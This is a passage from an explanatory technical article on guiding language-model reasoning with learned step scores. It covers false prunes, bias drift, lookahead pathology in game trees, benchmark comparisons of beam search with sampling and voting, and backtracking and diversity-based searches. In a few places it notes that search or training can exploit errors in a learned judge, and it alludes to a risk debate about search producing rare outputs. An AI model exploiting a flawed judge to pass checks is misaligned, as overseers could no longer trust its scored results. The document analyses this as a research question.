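A single false prune can lose a correct path. If the path has 20 branch points, the judge must accept it at all 20, so the chance of keeping it is the product of the chances of acceptance at each point. Each false continuation makes the solver explore a region with no solution before it backtracks, so the total extra work is at most the combined size of those regions.

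The solver did far better than the single-path prediction. These problems often have several routes to a solution, so a search that loses one can still succeed by another. If a problem had five independent routes, each with a 21% chance of surviving, at least one would survive about 70% of the time. Multiplying survival rates therefore underestimates the chance of success for a search that can try many routes, but it may be nearly right for a proof that depends on one unusual idea.

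False continuations can also do harm. When the solver had no advance warning of dead ends and turned back only on meeting a contradiction, it solved only 51% of the problems within its budget and returned to earlier choices an average of 518 times per solved problem. With perfect warnings, it solved all of them and averaged about two returns per problem. Missing half of the dead ends did no harm in the main test, probably because the solver has another chance to be warned at the next branch. At that rate, it would miss five warnings in a row only 3% of the time.

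The asymmetry also depends on the solver eventually trying every remaining branch and having exact rules for detecting contradictions. Beam search on a language model lacks both properties. It keeps a fixed number of candidates, so a false continuation can cause a false prune when a dead end that scores well displaces a viable candidate. A more lenient judge doesn't help unless the search also keeps more candidates.

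### Small errors that always point the same way

Random errors partly cancel over a long solution, but a fixed bias pushes in the same direction at every step. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show how far a small bias can skew a search. They study a method that draws each step with probability proportional to the base policy's probability times the score. If the scores are exact values, the method produces only successful outputs, in the same relative proportions as the base policy.

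In their first example, the base policy writes a string of H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the string succeeds if it contains no c. After h letters with no c, the chance of success is (2/3)^(H−h). The judge gives exactly this value, except that it overrates every string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. With exact scores, the search would write a and b equally often. With this judge, it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or about 1/2 + ε/4.

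Over H letters, the expected number of a's rises by about εH/4. The number of a's has a standard deviation of √H/2, so the shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. It grows with length even though no single score is wrong by more than a factor of 1 + ε. With an error of 10%, the search writes about 52 a's in 100 letters instead of 50, which would be hard to notice. In 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many.

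Statisticians measure such differences with total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. A distance of 1 means the distributions don't overlap. In this example, the distance is about 0.19 at 100 letters and 0.98 at 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum.

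Every string this search writes still succeeds, because the judge gives zero to any string containing a c. A search can therefore keep passing its final test while drifting steadily away from the outputs an unbiased search would produce. People on the other side of the dispute worry about this possibility.

Drift depends on whether the scores are consistent with one another, as well as on the size of the errors. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that drift doesn't grow with length if the score of each partial output equals the average score of its continuations under the base policy. The judge in the example breaks this rule because it overrates a string ending in a by ε but overrates that string's continuations by only ε/2 on average. Judges that learn to predict values directly from examples don't necessarily satisfy the rule either. Their scores can still hold enough information to prevent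 drift, since a method that sometimes deletes its latest steps avoids it.

In the second example, the base policy writes a string of 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The ideal search balances the reward against staying close to the base policy, and it writes a 1 about 73% of the time. But the judge's scores are one step late, so each partial string gets the value that was correct before its last digit. Both possible next digits then receive the same score, and the search writes a 1 only 50% of the time, as the base policy does.

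These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, yet they give the search no guidance. A judge's usefulness to a search therefore depends on whether it can distinguish between candidates that compete at the same moment, and its average error is a poor measure of this. Late scores are a plausible problem in mathematics, where a step's merit may become clear only when the solver uses it. They do less harm to a search that keeps several different partial solutions, because it can still compare them one step later.

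Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail even with no scoring errors. Suppose the base policy writes 20 random binary digits. A string earns a reward of 1 if it starts with 0 and its last ten digits are all 0, and a reward of 1/512 if it starts with 1. All other strings earn nothing. After starting with 0, the base policy earns the large reward once in 1,024 attempts, so the value of starting with 0 is 1/1,024, half the value of starting with 1. A greedy search correctly ranks 1 higher and ends with a reward of 1/512.

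A wider beam doesn't easily solve the problem. For the first ten digits, every string that starts with 1 outranks every string that starts with 0. The number of strings that start with 1 doubles with each digit, so even a beam of 500 would discard all the strings that start with 0. A search that chooses in proportion to value would start with 0 a third of the time, and the exact scores would then lead it to the full reward. The problem comes from using the base policy's average success to choose among partial solutions when the search itself could do much better than average.

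### Looking further ahead in games

Researchers studying game-playing programs encountered a related problem around 1980. A chess program can't examine every continuation, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards using a procedure called minimax. At each of its own turns it takes the highest value among the available moves, and at each of its opponent's turns it takes the lowest. Programmers generally believed that looking further ahead would produce better moves.

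Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that there are infinitely many games in which looking further ahead makes a program's choices worse. In these games, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones, and the errors in the estimates are independent. As the program looks further ahead without reaching the end of the game, its chance of choosing correctly approaches m/(m + n), the same as if it chose at random. The result holds for almost every way of estimating positions and for all but finitely many values of m and n. This happens because the deeper the program searches, the more likely it is to give all the available moves the same value, and it then has to guess.

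The mechanism resembles the extreme-value effect. Suppose a position offers two moves, both of which lose, and the program mistakes a losing position for a winning one 10% of the time. It will wrongly expect to win from the first position 19% of the time, because an error about either move is enough. Taking the highest and lowest of uncertain values can amplify errors like this at successive levels. Beal reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, and Pearl later studied the effect in an artificial game. It became known as lookahead pathology.

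Yet chess programs improved greatly by searching deeper. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) lists deeper search among the main reasons for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. The most common explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), is that nearby positions in real games resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be ahead after most sensible moves, so the values of neighbouring positions are related, whereas the simplest models treat them as independent.

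Recognising early endings may also help prevent deeper search from making decisions worse. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, dating from 1985) compared two ways of estimating positions in the same program. When the program recognised wins only at the bottom of the game tree, deeper search made its decisions worse. This problem disappeared when the program recognised wins at various levels. Chess games can end in checkmate at many depths, so a deeper search finds more results that need no estimate.

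A third explanation is that estimates become more accurate closer to the end of a game. In *Why Minimax Works*, Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) found that this alone removed the pathology from their model. But Nau had already found the pathology in Pearl's game even when estimates became much more accurate towards the end, so this isn't always enough. These results bear on Joo and Klabjan's assumption of shrinking noise. Better scores near the end can protect a search, but how much they help depends on how fast the scores improve and how the search combines them.

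Later experiments showed that looking further ahead can also hurt in real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that it did so in some situations in chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle called the 8-puzzle. They found the effect strongest in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and estimates that take only a few distinct values.

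The 8-puzzle has no opponent, which makes it closer to searching for a proof or a program. Pathfinding, the search for a route across a map, also has no opponent. According to *Thinking Too Much*, the pathology is a practical problem in pathfinding, not just a theoretical one.

Language-model search looks less favourable than chess on those three factors. A model can write an enormous number of next steps, and a single wrong sign can separate a viable proof from a hopeless one. Scores can also be coarse, like the three ratings GPT-4 gave in the Game of 24. But the comparison with minimax is loose, because beam search doesn't work backwards from later estimates. Neither Nau's theorem nor the success of chess programs is enough to predict how a particular search will behave. Chess programs also had exact rules for recognising a finished game at any depth, which a search lacks if it relies only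 on a learned judge.

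## What happened when language models were searched with learned step scores?

In most experiments with learned step scores, search has helped with small compute budgets but lost its advantage with large ones. A few searches have beaten strong alternatives, but much of their gain came from voting over many finished answers.

### Early results

Snell and colleagues found that their beam search did better than best-of-n on small budgets and often worse on large ones. The results also depended heavily on how hard the question was. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 answers per question from their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, and sorted the questions by its success rate into five levels. They then chose the best search settings for each level. With these settings, search nearly beat best-of-n at some budgets while using a quarter of the computation. On the hardest questions, extra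 computation helped very little.

Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled set of solutions, but found that even best-of-n could easily exploit its errors. They suspected that the solutions in that set, which GPT-4 had written, were too different from their own model's. They instead used a PRM that had learned from continuations by their own model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried both PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and dropped both. With PRMs, its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps as right or wrong, and they expected a model in training to learn to exploit any learned judge. Tree search was difficult because text has a huge number of possible continuations, and a value model good enough to guide every step was hard to train. *Value-Guided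 Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid the difficulty of defining a step.

These objections mainly concerned training a model with step scores and tree search. The DeepSeek team accepted that both can help when a trained model is in use. R1 still became a prominent example of the alternative, in which a model reasons at length in a single output and corrects itself along the way.

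### Search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how the advantage of search changes with its budget. They tested the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They ran step-level beam search with two kinds of judge: a value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will end in a right answer, and a PRM, which predicts whether each step is correct.

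A beam search that keeps 32 partial solutions per round ends with 32 complete ones, so Yu and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling, using 32 independent attempts. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table shows search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

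| Judge and number of samples | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 sample | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 samples | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 sample | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 samples | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At every level, search beat repeated sampling with one sample but fell behind with 32. Its coverage rose as it kept more partial solutions, but more slowly than repeated sampling's. Generating more candidates per round while keeping only eight didn't raise coverage and sometimes lowered it. On GSM8K, the gap at 32 samples was smaller, about 10 points with the value model and 5 with the PRM.

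The deficit generally grew with difficulty, although people most want search to help on hard problems. It was also larger on unfamiliar problems. When Yu and colleagues trained the models only on levels 1 to 4 and tested them on level 5, the value-model search trailed by 32.8 points instead of 23.9. The PRM results may partly reflect poor training data, since the public dataset used to train the PRM had noisy and missing labels.

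Two features of the comparison bias it in opposite directions. The first is its use of coverage, which counts a problem as solved even if 31 of the 32 solutions are wrong, on the assumption that a perfect final check will pick out the correct one. This favours repeated sampling, because independent attempts tend to vary more than the solutions that survive a beam search, which may all share the same first steps. Coverage is the right measure for a task with an exact test, such as writing a formal proof. Brown and colleagues found that without such a test, most of the extra coverage may never become extra correct answers.

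However, comparing the methods by number of complete solutions favours search. The search generated eight candidates for the next step from every partial solution it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as the same number of independent attempts. Even its lead with one sample compares a search that generated eight candidates per step with a single attempt.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined those that kept eight of 64 candidates per round. They had the language model complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called a candidate viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, there was a round in which the search had at least one viable candidate but kept none. In the rest, the language model hadn't written a viable candidate.

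That share may overstate the judge's mistakes on the hardest problems. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally promising, and the model would complete any of them correctly once in 200 attempts. With 16 completions each, about five candidates will appear viable by luck. A search that keeps eight of the 64 at random will miss all five about half the time. This method counts each such miss as a false prune, even though the search had no better choice.

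A further test gives stronger evidence against the judges. Yu and colleagues generated up to 256 candidates for the first step alone and checked whether the judge kept a viable one. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a viable candidate, but the judges' success rate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Over-optimization would produce a fall, which is hard to explain by luck because a random choice would keep a viable candidate equally often however many were generated.

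### Search against best-of-eight

People usually want one answer, so a comparison with best-of-n is closer to ordinary use. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) makes this comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues had developed for the same family of models. The last column shows how much text each method generated, with best-of-eight as 1.

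| Method | Average accuracy | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-eight, by the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote over eight answers | 71.4% | 1 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 of 24 candidates | 71.8–71.9% | 2.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 11 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0–48.1% | 8 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't significantly less accurate than best-of-eight, but they generated much more text. Greedy search was slightly but significantly less accurate, and it was the only search that generated less text than best-of-eight. Increasing its candidates from 6 to 20 per step more than tripled the text it generated and didn't improve accuracy.

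Greedy best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score anywhere in its tree. It reached a final answer only 53% to 57% of the time, probably because early steps often scored higher than later ones, so the search kept returning to them. Unfinished searches therefore explain most of its low accuracy. It stalled as the optimist predicts, but the other searches, guided by the same PRM, finished nearly every time.

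Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the PRM's scores predicted a correct final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline was inevitable because the outcome is less settled earlier in a solution. A correlation of 0.37 is not negligible, although part of it may come from the PRM telling easy problems from hard ones. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had trained on, than on most of the other benchmarks.

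The tree searches fit this pattern. Monte Carlo tree search, which used the PRM only to score finished solutions, had the best average ranking among them across the 23 sets. But the PRM also made errors in scoring finished solutions. At least one of the eight complete attempts was right on 79.8% of problems, while best-of-eight, which used the PRM to choose among them, scored about 7 percentage points lower.

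### Predicting which scores are wrong

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (ICLR 2026) tests the idea of spending more search effort where a PRM's scores are unreliable. The researchers trained a second model to predict when the scores would be wrong, and their search generated more candidates wherever this model estimated high uncertainty.

The second model worked well on new examples similar to its training data, but it didn't improve the search. With models trained to follow instructions, the method only matched ordinary beam search. With reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it made results worse, and the harm grew with the budget. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* attributes this to the search reaching unfamiliar partial solutions, on which both the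 PRM and the model checking it are unreliable.

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, report better results from a different method with the same name. They score each candidate repeatedly while switching off random parts of the PRM, and treat a large spread in the scores as a warning. In one example, the PRM scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76, but the wrong step's scores had about 30 times the variance. The search re-evaluates promising candidates whose scores are uncertain. They found that it was more accurate than other searches across several combinations of models and PRMs.

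The two results don't necessarily conflict. Song and colleagues searched with models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, while the other study's clear failure came with reasoning models. Song and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes that the PRM's errors average to zero across its varied versions. A fixed bias shared by all the versions would produce a wrong score with little spread, so the spread would not reveal the error.

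Larger searches can do worse because of how they choose branches to explore, as well as because of bad scores. Ugadiarov and Kuratov (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, studied a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The search's accuracy on GSM8K and the Game of 24 fell as its budget grew. They eliminated the decline by changing how the search chose branches, without changing the model or its training. Some of the failures that researchers blame on judges may therefore come from the search procedure.

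### Searches that beat their baselines

Wang and colleagues searched with reasoning models, whose solutions often exceed 10,000 tokens. To avoid defining a step, they divided each solution into blocks of 4,096 tokens. They trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions, labelled only by how each one ended. They made these solutions by cutting existing ones at random points and having a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write the rest.

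They then used the value model to guide the same small model on 120 problems from AIME and HMMT, two American high-school competitions. The search generated two continuations for every partial solution it kept, so it discarded half of the candidates in each round. It chose the final answer by a weighted majority vote, in which finished solutions with higher scores counted for more. All the methods below except the single attempt had a budget of 256 solutions.

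| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote, using the value model | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |
| At least one attempt correct | 63.9% |

Voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single attempt. Scoring finished solutions added 3.5 points, and choosing among partial solutions added another 2.5, or about three problems out of 120. The 2.5-point gain isn't much larger than the reported uncertainty in the two figures (1.0 and 1.4 points). However, Wang and colleagues also ran the same search with blocks chosen at random, and the value model's choices gave better results across budgets, so its scores for partial work were useful.

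Some of the gain may come from avoiding rambling solutions. Up to half of the small model's ordinary solutions hit their length limit, often without an answer, and the value model had learned to treat hitting the limit as a failure. Solutions from the search were about 12% shorter on average. It may be easier to recognise that a solution is repeating itself than to tell which of two sound approaches will work.

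*KARL* (2026), a paper from the software company Databricks, applied the same method to an agent that searches a large collection of documents. The agent answered questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which ask for a single person or thing that fits several clues. A separate model with 4 billion parameters learned from the agent's runs to predict whether a run would succeed. At every step, the agent wrote two candidates and continued with the one that scored higher. It completed 17 runs this way and chose an answer by weighted vote. Accuracy rose from 59.6% for a single ordinary run to 70.4%.

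That increase combines the effects of choosing steps and voting, and voting may account for most of it. A closely related version of the agent, trained on two tasks instead of one, improved from 58.5% to 69.5% without any step scores by making 20 independent runs and then combining their answers itself. Each guided run also needed about twice as much text, because the agent wrote two candidates for every step. Weighted voting did beat simple voting over the guided runs, which shows that the value model could judge finished runs.

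Step scores can also guide an evolutionary search that refines complete drafts. In a March 2026 test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote ten drafts for each problem and revised them over five rounds. The same model, given a different prompt, checked the drafts step by step. The search copied high-scoring drafts and rejected most rewrites that lowered a draft's score. Accuracy reached 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 76.7% for a majority vote over the original drafts. It rose from 58.9% to 75.4% on that year's HMMT and from 65.8% to 71.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

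The search cost almost eight times as much as the vote, though, so another refinement method is a fairer comparison. Repeatedly merging drafts without scoring their steps reached 87.8%, 77.8% and 68.6% on the same three benchmarks, at about 60% of the search's cost. Compared with this method, step scores helped slightly on two benchmarks and not on the third. The result is also weaker evidence that a model can judge partial work, because every draft was complete.

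### Why some searches did better

None of these studies varied all the relevant conditions at once, but comparing them suggests several explanations.

A search that uses longer blocks makes fewer choices, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. A typical solution in Wang and colleagues' search was about 11,000 tokens long and went through about three rounds of selection. Cinquin and colleagues' solutions had about nine steps, and Yu and colleagues allowed up to 30 steps on MATH. Because losses compound with each round, a judge that is too unreliable for 30 choices may be adequate for three. Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found that accuracy fell when blocks were much shorter than 4,096 tokens.

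The small number of rounds can't be the whole explanation, because the Databricks agent chose between candidates at every step of runs that could last 200 steps. But it considered only two candidates at a time. An ordinary run would have taken one of them at random, so a judge with random errors does little harm, and the larger of two errors is usually modest. Wang and colleagues also discarded only half of their candidates per round, and found that two continuations per partial solution worked best at every budget they tested. Cinquin and colleagues' beam search discarded five-sixths of its candidates, and Yu and colleagues' seven-eighths. Discarding a smaller share of candidates also keeps a model closer to its base policy, so it gives up some of the power that makes search a concern.

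Judges also seem to work better on the kind of text they were trained on. When Wang and colleagues used two existing PRMs with 7 billion parameters, search improved on a weighted vote by only 0.4 points. Their own smaller value model, trained on continuations by the model it was guiding, did much better. Value-guided search beat a simple majority vote by 6.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.9 with a 7-billion-parameter one, but by only 1.4 with a much stronger 14-billion-parameter one. The larger models had smaller search budgets, which may explain part of the drop.

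Training a value model on solutions from the model used in the search isn't enough, though. Yu and colleagues did this too, and their searches still fell behind, perhaps because several rounds of selection led to partial solutions unlike those in the training data.

The choice of final answer matters as much as the choices made during the search. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from search when they returned the solution with the highest final score. A vote among the solutions is safer because one overrated solution can't win by itself. Voting also differs from coverage, which requires only one correct answer per problem, and this may explain part of the contrast with Yu and colleagues. Suppose 32 independent attempts at each of two problems produce two correct answers per problem, and most of the others agree on the same wrong answer. Coverage is 100%, but a vote gets both problems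 wrong. A search that produces 20 correct answers to one problem and none to the other has only 50% coverage, but a vote gets one problem right.

The successful method relies on a vote, so it works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers or names can. Two good plans or research reports will almost never match. *KARL* used value-guided search only on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are short. For tasks with open-ended answers, the agent read several finished attempts and wrote a combined one.

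Mistakes may also be easier to recover from in document search than in most tasks. An agent can usually follow a poor query with a better one, whereas a wrong equation tends to spoil everything after it. Li and colleagues found that agents working on similar questions often change direction and still reach the right answer. Tasks in which early actions are hard to undo would be a harder test for the same judge.

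### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on school mathematics, and frontier systems in late 2026 are far more capable. The budget at which search falls behind, such as 32 samples, depends on the model, judge and benchmark, so it shouldn't be applied to current systems. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger judges or more training data would reduce the failures. Search tends to choose overrated candidates whatever the size of the model, but how serious this is depends on how much the judges have improved.

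Frontier systems also reason at length and correct their own mistakes within a single output, so an external search has less left to add. The smaller gain at 14 billion parameters and the failure of uncertainty-guided search on reasoning models are both consistent with this. But Wang and colleagues found that their search still helped after they trained the small model further with reinforcement learning. They also argue that developers can cheaply retrain a value model whenever the underlying model improves.

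The Databricks agent, the closest of these systems to the agents now in use, scored lower with value-guided search than a stronger model did without it. Even with 17 guided runs per question, it scored 70.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison, scored 75.9%. We can infer little from this about how much the same search would improve Opus 4.6.

The experiments provide the least evidence about outputs that the base policy would almost never produce, which are the main concern in the argument about risk. Wang and colleagues' small model solved 63.9% of the competition problems at least once in 256 attempts, so repeated sampling could solve most of them. When preparing data for the value model, they also removed the roughly 10% of problems that the small model had failed in all 56 attempts, because the value model could learn nothing from them.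 As a result, the value model's training data contained no successful solutions to the kind of problem where search would be needed most.

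## Can a search tolerate unreliable intermediate scores?

Scoring errors do the most damage in a search that can't undo its choices, such as greedy search or beam search. Other procedures use the same scores but are less affected by the errors, though they need more computation. Rohatgi and colleagues designed one that can return to earlier partial solutions, and proved that some kinds of scoring error slow it down without changing its final output.

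### Searching with backtracking

They named the algorithm VGB. It builds an output one step at a time, but it can also delete the latest step. From its current partial solution, it does the following:

1. For every possible next step, it multiplies the base policy's probability of writing that step by the score of the partial solution that would result. The product is the weight of moving forward to that partial solution.
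2. It uses the current partial solution's own score as the weight of moving back.
3. It picks one move at random, in proportion to the weights, and repeats from the new position.

Suppose the current partial solution scores 0.4, and the base policy is equally likely to write either of two next steps. If they lead to scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the forward weights are 0.35 and 0.25, and the search moves back 40% of the time. If they lead to scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the forward weights are 0.05 and 0.1, and the search moves back 73% of the time. The search is therefore more likely to undo a step when its continuations score poorly.

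VGB aims to sample from the base policy's distribution reweighted by the final reward. If outputs are either right or wrong, this target contains only the right ones, in the same proportions as under the base policy. VGB reaches the target because the intermediate scores cancel out. Each link in the tree has a weight equal to the base policy's probability of the longer text times that text's score. The rule above is equivalent to choosing among the links at the current position in proportion to their weights. In the long run, a random walk of this kind visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished output has only one link, so its frequency relative to other finished outputs depends only on its base-policy probability and its final score.

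Backtracking also corrects the error in the example where every score arrived one step late. In that example, a search that only moved forward wrote a 1 half the time instead of the ideal 73%. VGB is also equally likely to write either digit, but the late score arrives in time to affect whether it deletes that digit. It deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 only 41% of the time. With exact rewards for finished strings, the share of 1s in its outputs approaches 73%.

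The main guarantee assumes that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that scores for finished work are exact. For an output of H steps, VGB then gets as close as desired to the target in a number of moves that grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. A run may stop partway through an output, so getting a finished one can take about H runs, or about H³ moves in total. A small change to the algorithm reduces this total to about H². Doubling the length multiplies the number of moves by about eight without the change and about four with it. If a greedy search's chance of success instead shrinks by a fixed share at each step, doubling the length squares that chance, turning 1% into 0.01%.

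VGB is slow even with perfect scores. A partial solution's true value equals the average value of its continuations, so when scores are exact, the forward and backward weights are equal and the search moves back half the time. Finishing 30 steps takes about 900 moves, and finishing 300 takes about 90,000.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee seems to support the people who worry about search. In the earlier example of a ten-block output, the base policy wrote each block once in 16 attempts and the whole output once in 1.1 trillion. The computation VGB needs depends on the rate for each block, not the rate for the whole output. Ignoring constant factors, it would need about 100 moves with 16 candidate blocks each, or 1,600 blocks in total.

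But the required scores would be very hard to obtain. After a correct first block, the base policy completes the output about once in 69 billion attempts. The judge must estimate that probability to within a constant factor, and it must score any block that makes success impossible at exactly zero. Estimating the probability by sampling would take tens of billions of completions to see a single success. Rohatgi and colleagues don't address when ordinary training can produce accurate enough scores.

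Relative accuracy is hard to achieve even on easier problems. The judges that Lee and colleagues measured had typical errors of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too large to distinguish a value of 0.01 from one of 0.001. Monte Carlo labels are also often zero for viable steps. If a judge learned to score such a step zero, the guarantee would fail completely, because VGB would never take that step.

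The other condition is an exact score for finished work. Without one, VGB can't converge on the target, however long it runs. If the judge overrates one finished output by a factor of two, that output will appear twice as often as it should relative to the others. A weaker guarantee still holds if the relative errors are small on average over the target's own outputs. For outputs of 100 steps and an average error factor of two, at least 90% of what the target produces keeps at least 1/192,000 of its intended probability. This worst-case bound weakens in proportion to length rather than exponentially. Picking the good outputs from such a mixture still requires a reliable final check.

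### Tests on short outputs

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB only on short outputs. In one task, a small model they trained from scratch had to complete a string of round and square brackets so that every bracket was properly matched. They chose an unfamiliar opening that the model usually failed to complete, and drew 3,000 completions of 17 tokens from each method. The search had no exact final check.

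| Method | Correct | Distinct correct outputs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Sampling by score, no backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB, modified to reverse direction less often | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Backtracking greatly improved on sampling by score. But a greedy search that took the best of eight candidates at each step was more accurate than ordinary VGB and used about a third of the compute, though it kept producing the same few answers. VGB is less useful to someone who needs only one correct output, at least on tasks this short.

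The problem of late scores also arose in another task, where the judge was trained on examples. The outputs were strings of 32 to 50 binary digits, and the judge recognised a bad choice one digit after the search had made it. VGB found correct strings faster than the search without backtracking, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer, even though the judge's errors were too large for the guarantee to apply. In the bracket task, most mistakes came between the fourth and eighth tokens, and average scores fell soon afterwards. A search could therefore have detected many mistakes well before the end.

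The most realistic test used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write Python test cases of up to 32 tokens. VGB produced a more accurate mix of output lengths than the search without backtracking, but the two were about equal on the other measures of variety. VGB was more accurate when the judge used information from every token so far, but not when it used only the model's internal state at the last token.

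Later work extends the method to other kinds of generation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to models that fill in hidden tokens in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous data. In a small test of the continuous version with large scoring errors, the distance from the target was 2.78 after the method had returned to a finished sample 512 times, and 1.07 after 32,768 times. With exact scores, the distance was 1.00. Extra computation removed nearly all the effect of the errors, while several rival methods remained distorted.

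None of these tests involved long reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which can also return to earlier branches. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with beam search on MATH-500, using a PRM to guide both. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tree search scored 63.0% against beam search's 59.3%, using 2.2 times as many tokens. With the stronger Qwen3-32B, tree search scored 84.0% against 86.3%, using 2.8 times as many tokens.

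### Keeping dissimilar candidates

A search can also limit the effect of scoring errors without backtracking, by keeping candidates that are unlikely to share the same mistake. Huang and colleagues found that when a model continued the same partial solution several times, most pairs of continuations were near-duplicates. Copies of one overrated mistake can therefore easily fill a beam.

Joo and Klabjan designed maximin search to prevent this. It chooses the set of m candidates with the best guaranteed total value, assuming the worst plausible errors. If similar candidates have similar errors, that guaranteed value is

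(sum of the scores) − B√(sum of the similarities),

where B is the assumed size of the errors. The second sum covers every ordered pair of chosen candidates, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Four identical candidates therefore have a penalty of 4B, and four completely different ones a penalty of 2B.

Suppose a search must keep two of three candidates. Two are identical and score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third is completely different and scores 0.75. With B = 0.3, the identical pair is worth 1.78 − 0.60 = 1.18 and the best mixed pair is worth 1.65 − 0.42 = 1.23, so the search keeps the mixed pair. With B = 0.1, it would keep the identical pair. The method sets B automatically from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

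The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. Joo and Klabjan compared maximin search with five alternatives, including best-of-n and ordinary PRM-guided beam search, on four sets of mathematics problems with budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. They report that maximin search improved on PRM-guided beam search by 17–35% on average and was the best method in 14 of 16 settings.

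Those figures make the gains look larger than they were. Four of the 14 were ties. The percentages are also relative, and the published accuracies give average improvements of about 3–28%, or 1 to 4 percentage points. Much of that comes from two AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, where going from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling. The results on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, are more reliable:

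| Model and budget | Best-of-n | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 solutions | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, 64 solutions | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi, 16 solutions | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi, 64 solutions | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search was better in every row and added less than 1% to the running time. Added noise reduced the accuracy of ordinary beam search by 12.7%, but the same noise reduced that of maximin search by only 1.4%. However, variety can keep a viable candidate in the search only if its score is already fairly close to those of its rivals, so it does little for a vital step that the judge rates as worthless.

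### Completing the work before scoring it

Another remedy is to score every candidate during the search by Monte Carlo completion instead of judging the partial work itself. Each trial completion is called a rollout. If the final check is exact, this removes the biases of a learned judge and leaves only chance error.

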